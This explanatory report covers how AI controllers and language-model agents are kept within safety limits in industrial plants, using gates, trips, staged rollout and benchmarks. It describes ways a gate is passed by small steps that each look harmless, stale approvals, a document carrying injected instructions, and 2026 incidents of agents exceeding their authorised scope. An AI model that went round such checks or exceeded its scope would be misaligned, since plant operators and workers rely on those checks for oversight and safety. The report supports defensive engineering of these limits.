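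Nuclear regulators have mostly published principles. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators advise developers to judge an AI system by the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy, and to build on existing nuclear safety engineering. The paper sets no requirements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) also includes a scale of autonomy, from AI that offers insight to machines that decide without human intervention.

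Older rules restrict AI more than either document does. For existing American power reactors, 10 CFR 50.54, which long predates modern AI, requires a licensed operator at the controls and allows only licensed operators to handle them. This leaves little room for a learned controller that adjusts reactor power on its own. These rules may soon change, because a presidential order of May 2025 requires the commission to overhaul its regulations by November 2026.

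### What the limits cost

Even where the rules allow closed-loop AI, the limits can cancel most of its savings. The AI's highest set point on the reactor is 168 °C, which is 12 °C below the safe operating limit. Eight of those degrees lie between the alarm and the safe limit and would be there without AI. The other four keep the AI's set point below the alarm. If each extra degree gave 0.5% more product, the reactor would produce 1% less with the AI at 168 °C than with an operator running it at 170 °C, the top of the normal range.

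Part of that loss may be unnecessary. The ceiling of 168 °C allows for an overshoot of up to 3 °C. If the AI can limit the overshoot to 1 °C by adjusting the set point before the feed change takes effect, the same reasoning would allow a ceiling of 170 °C. But the owners can find this out only by first running the AI under the 168 °C ceiling.

The engineering work is a heavier burden for small plants. Each site needs its own hazard study, limits and tests, because the results from one reactor don't apply to another with a different valve or steam supply. A supplier can reuse the filter software and the learning method, but CISA points out that many plants have older equipment without standard data formats, so even connecting the AI can take custom work.

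Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing a site costs €300,000 and upkeep costs €50,000 a year. The AI runs 80% of the time and cuts steam use by 6% while running. A unit that spends €2 million a year on steam then saves €96,000, or €46,000 after upkeep, and takes six and a half years to recover the preparation cost. A unit that spends €20 million a year recovers it in four months. Even without safety concerns, this difference would largely confine bounded AI to large equipment that uses a lot of energy.

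Freezing models also reduces the time an AI can spend in control, because engineers have to retrain the models offline and test them again when the plant changes. If every new version has to spend six weeks giving advice before it may take control, a plant that retrains once a year has the AI in control for 46 weeks of the year, while one that changes its product and retrains every quarter has it in control for only 28.

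Retraining also restarts the count of error-free hours. A plant that retrains every year can collect at most 8,760 hours with one version, which is enough to show a rate below one error every four months. Owners must therefore choose between a model that fits the plant as it is now and one with a long record. CISA and its partners advise owners to keep refining models with new plant data, which reduces drift but discards some of the evidence for the previous version.

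The AI Act allows some changes without a new assessment. A supplier can describe planned changes in advance, and a change within that description does not count as a substantial modification. For the reactor, the supplier might get approval for a procedure that refits the model to each new batch of the same catalyst. The approval would not cover a different type of catalyst.

### Start-ups, shutdowns and upsets

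The reactor's AI is allowed to run only in steady conditions, but plants are more dangerous at other times. The US Chemical Safety Board cites an industry estimate that incidents are five times as likely during start-up as during normal operation. In 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. The escaping liquid caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

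Plant start-ups are hard for AI partly because there are few to learn from. A plant that starts twice a year has twelve on record after six years. If an AI handled twelve start-ups without an error, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 22% of start-ups. During a start-up, valves and pumps also work far from their usual settings, and the plant passes through temperatures at which nobody runs it for long.

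Upsets are a harder problem than start-ups because the next one may not resemble any earlier one. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that surprises are inherent in tightly connected infrastructure and that more advanced technology won't eliminate them. In conditions its training didn't cover, an AI may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The argument is based on crisis research rather than trials of AI controllers, and much of it also applies to human operators, who see just as few start-ups. It therefore gives more reason to be cautious about the AI than to trust the operators who take over from it.

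An AI doesn't need control of a plant to be useful at times such as start-up. At Texas City, a faulty instrument showed the level in the tower falling while feed was flowing in and almost nothing was flowing out. A program that compared the two flows could have warned the operators, and it would have needed neither a learned model nor control of any valve. AI that only monitors can extend such checks to faults that are harder to describe, although frequent doubtful warnings during a start-up would distract operators when they are busiest.

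### The case that limits widen use

Supporters of bounded operation object that this argument blames the limits for a problem they solve. They argue that without the limits, the owner of a dangerous plant would have to trust the AI completely, and would refuse to do so. This objection has considerable merit, and the testing formula shows how much.

Suppose the owners will accept one accident in 1,000 years, and any dangerous error by the AI causes an accident unless something stops it. Without separate protection, they would need 3,000 years of error-free running to show that the AI meets this limit. If an independent trip stops all but 1 in 100 dangerous errors, the AI may make one every ten years, and showing that takes 30 years. If the trip fails on only 1 in 1,000 demands, the AI may make one a year, and showing that takes three years, which is long but feasible.

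EASA applies the same reasoning to software tools. In its September paper, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool would need approval in proportion to the risk.

The limits narrow the use of AI only compared with an AI that people could trust without them, and nobody can yet show that such an AI exists. The limits help least where there is no independent check, such as a safety trip, which is often the case for an aircraft in flight or a robot working among people.

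The objection doesn't cover every limit. Some are tighter than the hazard requires, as engineers found in the building trials when they relaxed a few. Keeping AI out of a task also reduces safety if the AI would do that task better than people. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, EASA's draft accounts for this with a "net safety benefit". If a system clearly makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one step, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. The idea is sound, but it requires evidence of benefit before the system is in wide use, when such evidence is hardest to get.

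### Widening an envelope in stages

Owners usually start with a small envelope and enlarge it. Google's cooling AI and the ENEOS controller both gave advice before they took control. EASA's levels follow the same path, which most aviation companies plan to take: the AI first helps a person decide, then acts under that person's full oversight, and finally acts with a distant supervisor or none. Each stage produces a different kind of evidence:

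| Stage | What the owner can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: nobody acts on the AI's output | How often it differs from what operators did | What would have happened if someone had followed it |
| Advice | How often operators refuse, and why | Bad advice that operators accept out of habit |
| Supervised control | Filter interventions, alarms, operator takeovers | Problems that operators correct without recording them |
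| Unattended control | Trips, near misses, handovers to the fallback | Rare events that have not happened yet |

Although the advice stage is short, it provides useful evidence because it tests many decisions. At 12 moves a shift and three shifts a day, the reactor's AI would make about 6,500 recommendations in six months. If operators found none of them dangerous, they could be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous recommendations is below about 1 in 2,200. At 36 moves a day, a rate near that limit would still mean about one dangerous move every two months. Letting the AI take control on this evidence is reasonable only because the filter, the alarm and the trip remain in place.

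Under supervised control, small excursions provide evidence of how often large ones will occur. Suppose the temperature passes 168 °C a hundred times in six months, 171 °C ten times and 174 °C once. If each further 3 °C rise is ten times rarer, the temperature will reach the trip point of 177 °C about once in five years. The estimate fails if the process behaves differently at higher temperatures, as when a side reaction in a reactor begins to supply its own heat.

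In the Finnish trade magazine ETN, Timo Lindfors, who heads the networking business of the IT company Advania, described the usual way to loosen an AI's limits. He said the AI should begin with tasks whose consequences people can manage, and its limits can loosen as things prove to work. He would also require a plan for undoing each change before the AI makes it. Lindfors was talking about factory computer networks, and he knew of no Finnish plant where AI changes them without human approval.

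His rule has two weaknesses on a process plant. First, operators can't reverse a gas release the way they can restore a network setting. Second, "things prove to work" may only mean that conditions were easy. If each quiet month justifies a wider limit, the envelope grows until something goes wrong. A safer procedure specifies in advance which conditions the AI must have operated through, how many times, and which events will shrink the envelope again. Before raising the reactor's ceiling, for example, the engineers might require twenty feed changes and two cold spells without an alarm.

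CISA and its partners suggest that owners can also loosen limits as experience grows by moving from fixed thresholds to software that detects anomalies. Owners should be slow to follow this advice. A fixed threshold is crude, but engineers know exactly when it will act. The detectors that Hartung and colleagues tested did much worse on a real distillation plant than in simulation. Adding a detector to a fixed threshold is far less risky than replacing the threshold with a detector.

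The approval process can also continue after a system enters service. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, described such a plan for an AI system that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that certification might come early in 2026, with safety assessment continuing once the system was flying. The regulator can then act on evidence that no test before approval could provide, as long as it is willing to withdraw the approval.

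The step from supervised to unattended control needs the most care because it removes a layer of protection. Suppose operators catch nine out of ten of the AI's dangerous moves, and the trip has to stop the tenth. A trip that acts once in ten years under supervision would act once a year without it. An owner who looked only at the trip's record would not see the problem until supervision ended. Operators therefore have to log every intervention, and engineers have to count a dangerous move as a failure of the AI even if an operator stopped it.

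## General-purpose models and agents inside industrial limits

Each learned controller described so far was trained for one unit and outputs a few numbers, such as a valve position or a set point. A language-model agent produces text, and other software treats some of that text as commands, known as tool calls. A tool call might start a spare pump, change a set point or add a line to the shift log. A general robot model produces movements, including movements for tasks it was not trained on.

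Checking that numbers stay within range would miss much of the harm these systems could do. The command "Start pump B" is the same whether the pump is idle or a fitter has its casing open. A false log entry saying that a pipe is drained doesn't move a valve, but it could lead a fitter to cut into a full pipe. A path and speed that are safe for a robot arm holding a sponge may be dangerous when it holds an open beaker of acid.

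### Two permitted commands that overfill a tank

Suppose a tank with a capacity of 20 cubic metres contains 12. Liquid enters at 1 cubic metre a minute when the inlet is open and leaves at the same rate when the outlet is open. An agent may open or close either valve. It can safely open the inlet while the outlet is open, or close the outlet while the inlet is shut. If it does both, the volume rises by 1 cubic metre a minute and the tank overflows after eight minutes.

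| Limit | Does it prevent the overflow? |
|---|---|
| List of allowed commands | No, both commands are on the list |
| Range of 0 to 100% for each valve | No, both settings are in range |
| At most 12 valve moves a shift | No, the agent needs only two |
| Ban on sending both commands in one plan | Only if the agent sends them together |
| Interlock: the inlet opens only while the outlet is open | Only if the outlet closes first |
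| Forecast of the level from the actual valve positions | Yes, if it looks far enough ahead |
| Trip that shuts the inlet at 18 cubic metres | Yes, whoever moved the valves |

A second interlock could stop the outlet from closing while the inlet is open. But neither interlock would help if the outlet pipe were blocked, and engineers would have to think of every dangerous combination of commands in advance. Thirty commands make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The trip responds to the level, whatever caused it, so engineers don't have to list these combinations for it to work.

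However, limits on plant state work only for things the plant measures. If the agent sends acid to a tank of caustic, the tank's level may look normal until the two react. The plant's sensors also may not detect a fitter working on a pump, so the best protection is still a padlock on the pump's switch.

### A gate between the model and the plant

In most designs for agents in process plants, a language model proposes an action and a conventional program, usually called a gate, allows or blocks it by fixed rules. The gate is a safety filter that takes text as input. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), for example, the gate checks a recovery plan against interlocks, operating limits and the physics of the process. If the gate rejects the plan, the model can try again, and a safe fallback takes over if no plan passes.

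*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) sets out the most detailed rules for such a gate. It is a method for evaluating agents' advice, and it assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. An agent may correctly recognise that a reactor has lost its cooling, then recommend a step that exceeds its authority or relies on a suspect flow meter.

The agent has to submit a structured record with its proposed action, its diagnosis, the evidence for it, the checks it has made and a way to recover if the action goes wrong. The record then goes through five gates:

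- **T0:** Is the record complete and valid?
- **T1:** Is the evidence real, current and consistent with the state of the plant?
- **T2:** Does the record address the relevant hazard?
- **T3:** Do the agent's authority and the plant's procedures allow this action now?
- **T4:** Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable?

A record that fails any of the five gates gets no score. Records that pass all five get a weighted score, with 20% for T3. Without the gates, an action that was perfect except that the agent had no authority to take it could score 80%. Waiting, verifying a reading and calling a person count as valid answers. In one of the distillation cases, the agent has to pass the decision to someone with more authority.

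The August release of ADMITBench contains no model scores, so it doesn't yet show how good any model is. It covers two simulated settings, a reactor and a distillation column, both written by the same team. Misra and colleagues also say that its verdicts depend on the quality of the rules engineers put into it. The same record always gets the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong if the rules omit a procedure.

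### Language models on a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) builds these gates into a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight basic control loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective interlocks. When something fails, a language model may change set points or the feed rate, start a standby pump, or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. It can't alter or bypass the interlocks. Each set point has a permitted range, but the paper states that staying within these ranges doesn't guarantee the plant stays within safe limits.

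The tests covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a leak. Without an agent, 18 ended in a plant stop. The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, when it could make a new decision every five minutes.

| Check on the model's proposals | Plant stops in 20 scenarios | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Valid command format and range only | 9 | $179,000 |
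| Second call to the same language model | 11 | $135,000 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | $260,000 |
| Gates T0 to T3 | 5 | $259,000 |
| Gates T0 to T4 | 6 | $237,000 |

The language-model judge did worse than having no judge. It approved some proposals that preceded a shutdown and rejected others that could have helped. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that two calls to the same model may make the same mistakes, a common-cause problem familiar to safety engineers from duplicated sensors. With Llama 3.2 3B, a still smaller model, the plant stopped 13 times without a check, 15 times with the judge and 7 times with rule-based gates.

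Five stops may be close to the best possible result, because in four scenarios the condenser lost its cooling and no single action the researchers tested afterwards could have prevented a stop. The dollar figures add little information beyond the number of stops, since an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop makes up about 90% of the total loss.

The test favoured the agents in several ways. The simulation that checked their proposals was an exact copy of the plant, including its faults, and the plant-specific rules for the gates included the 20 test cases. The researchers also stopped the clock while the model was working. The plant trips about seven minutes after the reflux pump fails. In a separate test, detecting that fault took two minutes, which would leave about five minutes for up to four proposals and their checks. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so the difference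 between five and six stops means nothing, and even the difference between nine and five could be partly luck.

The models were also small, and a larger one might need the gate less often. But the results suggest that a check against written rules or a simulation is more useful than a second check by the same model.

### When every step passes

A gate that checks one proposal at a time can allow a dangerous sequence. The T4 gate in OperAItor simulates the next 30 minutes and calculates how much of the safety margin would remain. For an upper limit, the formula is:

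margin = (limit − highest predicted value) / (limit − normal value)

The gate blocks an action if the forecast crosses the limit, or if the action leaves the margin more than 0.2 lower than doing nothing would.

Suppose the tank's normal level is 12 cubic metres, the limit is 18, and the outlet is closed. The agent asks to open the inlet by 3%, which adds 0.03 cubic metres a minute. In 30 minutes, the level would reach 12.9, leaving a margin of 0.85. Doing nothing would leave a margin of 1, so the loss is 0.15 and the gate passes the request. The agent then asks for another 3% every half hour:

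| Time | Level | Margin if the agent does nothing | Margin after another 3% | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 12.0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | Pass |
| 30 minutes | 12.9 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Pass |
| 60 minutes | 14.7 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Pass |
| 90 minutes | 17.4 | Below zero | Below zero | Block |

The block comes too late to help, because the inlet is already 9% open and the level will reach the trip about seven minutes later unless someone closes the inlet. The gate would allow the agent to do this but can't force it to. The gate's weakness is that it compares each request with doing nothing, so each step makes the next comparison more lenient. Measuring every forecast against the normal level, with a minimum margin of 0.5, would have blocked the third request.

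*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports a similar failure with a real language model on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the target purities for the column's two products, while conventional controllers moved the valves. A safety gate ran a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead and checked the result against nine limits.

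After a rise in feed, the model sometimes treated the column's drifting state as its new target. The bottom product should have contained 1% of the lighter liquid, and the gate's limit was 3%. In one run without the gate, the share drifted to 69%. With the gate in place, the early requests still passed because each was harmless alone, and the gate intervened only when the forecast crossed a limit. The gate kept the error small, but it held the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. It later blocked the model's attempt to return to the proper target.

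At one operating point, the drift occurred in 6 of 10 runs without the gate. Adding one line to the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, reduced this to 0 of 10. The change clearly helped, but ten runs without drift are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Of the gate's 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the target purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so even the smallest overshoot counted as a breach. At one operating point, the gate rejected the normal target and ended all 50 runs at the first step. The limit needed to be set some distance from the target, just as the earlier reactor's highest set point has to stay below its alarm.

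Even a well-behaved agent may be the wrong tool for routine control. The agent's error was about a third of a conventional predictive controller's when the simulated column started far from its target, but about ten times the controller's when the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances. Rosenthal therefore recommends the conventional controller as the default, with a gated agent only where the plant needs new targets. A second language model was also worse than the controller at rejecting disturbances, but it completed only 33 of 800 runs when the column started far from its target. The first agent's advantage on that task may therefore be specific to one model and one simulated column.

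### Commands that arrive too late

A gate can approve a command that is correct when checked but wrong by the time it takes effect. Suppose an agent asks to open the tank's inlet while the outlet is open. The gate approves the request, which then waits 90 seconds for an operator to confirm it. During that time, someone else closes the outlet. The operator confirms the request, and the inlet opens even though the gate's check is out of date.

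*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, October 2026) calls this kind of failure the execution gap. In the study, each command includes the conditions it depends on and its expiry time. The researchers tested where the last check should take place, using a command to restart an assembly line that an operator had just paused to clear a jam. They replayed prepared commands and did not use a language model.

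| Last check | Restarted a paused line | Restarted a line that had been paused and resumed |
|---|---|---|
| At a gateway, using a copy of the line's state | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| In the controller: is the line running now? | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| In the controller: has the line's state changed since the last check? | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The gateway failed because its copy was a few milliseconds out of date. The failure rate of about half depends on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so it doesn't predict the rate in a factory. More generally, any check on a copy leaves a period in which a change can go unnoticed, and a faster gateway only shortens that period.

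Whether the second column matters depends on the plant. If someone pauses the line, reaches in and resumes it, a command the agent gave before the pause may no longer make sense, even though the line is running again. The strictest check detects this by giving the line's state a version number that goes up with every change.

The version number has to track only the state that the command depends on. In another test, the controller also held three fast-changing values unrelated to the command. When every change raised a single version number, between 37% and 100% of valid commands never ran. The controller rejected none of 800 commands when the version number tracked only the line's own state.

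A command can still omit a condition that matters. When the restart command didn't require the line to be running, it was accepted after every pause. D'Agati and colleagues therefore let the operator attach conditions that the agent can't remove. For the tank, one such condition would require the outlet to be open.

A check that blocks a stop command can itself be dangerous, so in this design stop commands skip these checks and cancel earlier commands to the same machine. The operator's policy defines which commands count as stops. This takes some care on a process plant, because closing the tank's inlet stops the filling, but closing its outlet may start an overflow.

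D'Agati and colleagues also used a production log to estimate how often conditions change while a decision waits. Within a minute, fewer than 1% of decisions became outdated, except for decisions made just as a machine fell idle. Within an hour, 5% to 43% did. The log comes from one workshop, and all the controllers in the tests were software without physical inputs or outputs. The method checks only whether the stated conditions still hold. The machine's own safety controller remains responsible for force limits, collision protection and certified stops.

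### Human approval and read-only access

Many plants will want a person to approve risky actions while routine ones go ahead. If the plant grades each command separately, opening a tank's inlet and closing its outlet may both count as routine, and neither will need approval even though together they could overfill the tank. The threshold should therefore depend on the predicted state of the plant, for example by requiring approval for anything that would take the tank above 15 cubic metres. The agent shouldn't grade its own requests, since a model that misunderstands the situation will probably misjudge the risk as well.

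Human approval creates delay, so the controller has to repeat its checks after the person approves an action. The person also reads the agent's explanation, which Misra and colleagues warn can sound credible even when the action is unsafe. A well-written explanation may sway a tired operator, although it has no effect on a gate.

ADMITBench distinguishes three levels of authority. At the lowest level, the model may only explain and advise. At the middle level, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. At the highest level, it may act within a fixed set of commands and limits. Unreliable sensor data can reduce the model's authority, but the model can't increase it by arguing that the situation requires more.

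Zheng and colleagues propose keeping general-purpose models out of direct control. In their research agenda, these models help to interpret camera images, draft specifications and suggest plans, and separate tools check the results wherever engineers can define "correct" exactly. This suits a language model's strengths, because a draft can be reviewed before it has any physical effect, unlike a command sent directly to a valve. However, the agenda is still a proposal, and engineers may be able to specify only a small part of this work exactly.

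Read-only access is the simplest limit, and it fits the cybersecurity agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions. Honeywell's alarm-forecasting assistant, described earlier, is advisory in this way. But read-only access only prevents the agent from sending commands. The agent could still produce the false log entry about the drained pipe, and a worker could believe it and act on it. Plants already require a fitter to test a pipe before cutting into it, and that rule should stay however reliable the agent seems.

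### General robot models

A fixed factory robot repeats a programmed path, so engineers can fence off the space it needs. A general robot model can combine vision, language and control. If someone asks it to "clear the bench", the danger depends on what is on the bench and who is standing beside it.

Some numerical limits still apply. The robot's own safety controller can limit its speed and force, and stop it when a person comes too close, whatever commands the model sends. These limits protect people from the arm much better than from what it is holding. The robot could put a solvent bottle on a hot plate without exceeding any of them.

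The checking layer for robots by Qin and colleagues, described earlier, addresses part of this by applying different rules in different settings. An action acceptable in simulation may be forbidden on a real robot, or need approval where people share the space. When something went wrong in their simulated trials, the layer recovered in about 91% of cases. Recovery is harder with a real robot because some actions, such as dropping a glass container, can't be undone.

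In SafeAgentBench, a test of agents that plan physical tasks, even the most cautious system refused only 10% of hazardous requests. Newer models may do much better. But a refusal depends on the model recognising the hazard, so it can't count as an independent layer of protection in a factory.

### Which guarantees carry over

The trip works equally well whether a language model or a learned controller runs the plant, because it responds only to the plant's state. Ranges for set points and limits on how fast they can change also carry over. If an agent can only choose the earlier reactor's temperature set point between 155 and 168 °C, the filters already described apply unchanged. The guarantees weaken as the agent gains other kinds of action, because the filter then needs a model of how each one affects the plant. Engineers can model the effect of a pump or a valve, but they have no equation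 for the effect of a sentence in the shift log.

Validated conditions are much harder to define for text than for measurements. Engineers can specify that feed moisture must stay between 0.1 and 0.4%, but a maintenance note has no such range. Text can also contain instructions, so a supplier's document could include one that leads an agent to ignore its procedures. A gate would still block a forbidden command, but it might pass a permitted one sent for a bad reason.

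Test results also become outdated more easily. Adding one line to the prompt completely changed the behaviour of Rosenthal's agent, so a plant has to treat the prompt as part of the controller and review every edit. The company hosting the model can also change how the model behaves. Rosenthal asked for the model's step-by-step reasoning to be switched off, but the host's software left it on. Runs with the same starting settings gave different results, so one successful retest doesn't show that a fault is gone.

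Agents are attractive because they can do many kinds of task, but this variety leaves less evidence about how reliably they do each one. The reactor's AI would make about 6,500 recommendations of the same kind in six months. If an agent spread the same number over 500 kinds of task, each would come up 13 times. Thirteen decisions without an error show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails at that task less than about 21% of the time.

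An owner can pool the results if the tasks are similar, but nobody has shown that skill at restarting pumps predicts skill at handling a leak. Until someone does, it is better to give the agent a few kinds of command, each covered by a limit on the state of the plant. The agent could reasonably operate a tank's valves with an independent level trip in place. It should not choose which chemical goes into the tank until an instrument can detect the wrong one before it enters.

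## Whether more general systems could replace bounded ones

A site with forty bounded AI systems needs a separate set of limits, a tested model and a filter for each. Its owner might well ask whether one general-purpose system could replace all forty. The table compares the two approaches as of late 2026.

| | Bounded system | General-purpose model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One unit, a few settings | Many units, plus documents, plans and questions from staff |
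| Unfamiliar situations | Hands over control | May work out a good response, or a confident wrong one |
| Reliability | Measurable, because the same decision recurs | Varies by task, with few trials of each |
| Verification | Engineers can prove simple rules and calculate recoverable states | Mostly confined to the gates, ranges and trips around the model |
| Cost per site | High, since each site needs its own model, limits and tests | Lower for the model, but the limits and tests remain |
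| Who answers for a failure | The plant's operator, with written limits to trace the fault | The plant's operator, with more places for the fault to hide |

The last row needs some explanation. The operator answers to the safety regulator whichever system it buys, but it also has to find the cause of any failure. If the reactor's AI requests 169 °C and the filter lets the request through, the filter is faulty. If an agent misreads a shift log and starts the wrong pump, the cause could be the log, the prompt, the gate's rules or a change the hosting company made overnight. Suppliers will probably be slower to accept liability for a product when nobody can specify what it should do in each case.

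### The case for one system in many plants

The plainest argument for more general systems is that they could cost less to set up. In the earlier invented example, a small unit took six and a half years to recover the €300,000 spent on preparing the site. If a general model could learn the plant from its drawings and manuals, and preparation fell to €50,000, recovering the cost would take about 13 months. The real saving would be smaller, because the hazard study, the limits and the site tests concern the plant as much as the AI and would still be needed. If they make up half the cost, preparation can't fall below €150,000, which would still take over three years to recover. Even that reduction would make the system worthwhile for many plants that are now too small.

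A shared system also collects evidence faster. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, using the example of self-driving vehicles, that machines that pool what they learn gather experience in proportion to their number. A thousand plants running the same model for four months would log about 2.9 million hours. If no dangerous error occurred, those hours would support a dangerous-error rate below about one per million hours, which a single plant would need more than 300 years to show. As before, though, plants are rarely similar enough to count as one test. Sharing a model also creates a risk of common-cause failure, since one faulty update could reach all thousand plants on the same day.

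The most interesting argument for more general systems is that a bounded system hands over at the edge of its envelope, so someone else has to handle the most difficult upsets. For example, a reactor might lose cooling while a level gauge is stuck and a fitter has just radioed in about a strange smell. No table of limits covers that combination. A general model could connect the radio message with the pump drawings and a similar accident elsewhere, and suggest a response within seconds. On the simulated acetone plant described earlier, small language models behind rule-based gates substantially reduced plant stops, though the researchers had chosen the faults themselves.

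Nobody can test judgement on unforeseen situations. This is also true of human operators, whom plants trust anyway, so it would be unfair to hold it against the model alone. But it is a much better argument for having the model advise operators during an upset than for letting it control the valves. An operator who needs 15 minutes to diagnose a fault would gain a lot from a good suggestion in the first minute, and the safety trip is still in place if the suggestion is bad.

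### From software tasks to failure rates

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, expresses progress as a "time horizon". A model's 50% horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people on each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The models had no time limit and failed only by submitting a wrong answer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds.

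METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour and a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours, which it later lowered to about 12. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a separate test in which the same model rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

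An 80% success rate still means failing one task in five, and the two horizons can't be extrapolated to the success rates a plant needs. If a model made mistakes at a steady rate as it worked, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 4.7 hours, but METR's estimate was one hour. Under the steady-rate assumption, the model would succeed 99.9% of the time on tasks of up to 75 seconds. An S-shaped curve through both of METR's points, the kind METR fits, puts that limit at a tenth of a second. Neither figure is usable, because METR did not design its tests to measure such rare failures.

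The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the test. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The tasks are mostly software work, where a wrong answer does no damage and the model has no time limit, whereas a reactor keeps heating while the model computes a response.

Suppose, generously, that an AI gets 99.9% of its decisions right and makes one every five minutes, or 288 a day. If the errors are independent:

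chance of a day without an error = 0.999²⁸⁸ ≈ 75%

The AI would make at least one error on one day in four, and about 105 errors a year. If every error counted as a failure, it could make only one error in 1.2 million decisions to meet HSE's figure for an unrated control system, which is one failure in 100,000 hours.

Errors usually aren't independent, and ten wrong moves in the same direction are more dangerous than ten scattered ones. Yet a monthly report would look much better if errors came in runs of ten, because about 97% of days would be free of them.

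Most errors are also harmless. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the AI makes a dangerous error about every nine and a half years. With a trip that fails on 1 in 100 demands, an accident would happen about every 950 years, so an owner learns very little from the AI's success rate without knowing what safeguards would catch its errors.

### Forecasts and the life of a plant

Forecasters disagree by decades about how soon better models might close the gap. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending, but still suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could be about three years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's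 expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's definition of AGI was demanding but covered mainly non-physical jobs, so even an early date would not settle whether such a system could run a refinery.

A plant owner has to plan for both forecasts because control equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years. It makes sense to buy protection that works with any AI, such as trips and most safety filters. If a far better model arrives in 2029, the owner can put it behind the same trip.

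Fast progress also shortens each model's operating record. A plant that adopts a new model every four months restarts its count of error-free hours each time, so the count never exceeds about 2,900.

### Many services instead of one agent

In his report, Drexler mainly argues that people can have very capable AI without building a single all-purpose agent. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many task-focused systems together cover every task people want done. One of these services develops new ones, so the collection can keep growing. Drexler thinks an agent with broad goals of its own would add little because the services could already do its work.

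In a plant, this would mean, for example, forty bounded controllers and a service that builds new ones. This has a safety advantage because separate systems can test and criticise one another, but only if they differ in more than name. Forty copies of one model would provide hardly any independent checking.

Drexler sees no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent, and warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. The earlier conflict between the reactor's AI and the boiler house's AI was a mild version of this problem.

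An older proposal goes further by removing the AI's power to act. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* traces it to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued in 2012 that AGI could be a tool and that people should expect it to be one. A tool, in this sense, is usually understood to produce an answer or a plan and leave a person to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that a safe tool would not be easy to build and that it was not obvious AI would develop that way. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI confined to calculation would be less intelligent and less efficient than AI that can act.

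There are several reasons to expect tools to turn into agents. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planner looking for the best use of its owner's resources will find that it is one of them. If an operator asks an advisory model for the cheapest way to run the reactor, the best plan may well be to let the model set the temperature every five minutes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training for effectiveness makes AI more agent-like, and that AI companies want agents because their customers do.

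Industrial experience supports the prediction, though for the more mundane reason that direct control saves people work. Google's cooling AI and the ENEOS controller both moved from advice to control, but they kept their limits. These cases suggest that an "advice only" rule is unstable wherever the advice is good. They are much weaker evidence against an operating envelope, which applies to whoever or whatever is in control. In several incidents in 2026, instructions alone did not keep some agents within their authorised scope, so the envelope has to be one that the agent can't edit or argue its way around.

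### Guarantees relative to a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, try to extend the engineering approach to much more capable AI. They want every such system to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
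- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or puts a bound on the chance that it doesn't.

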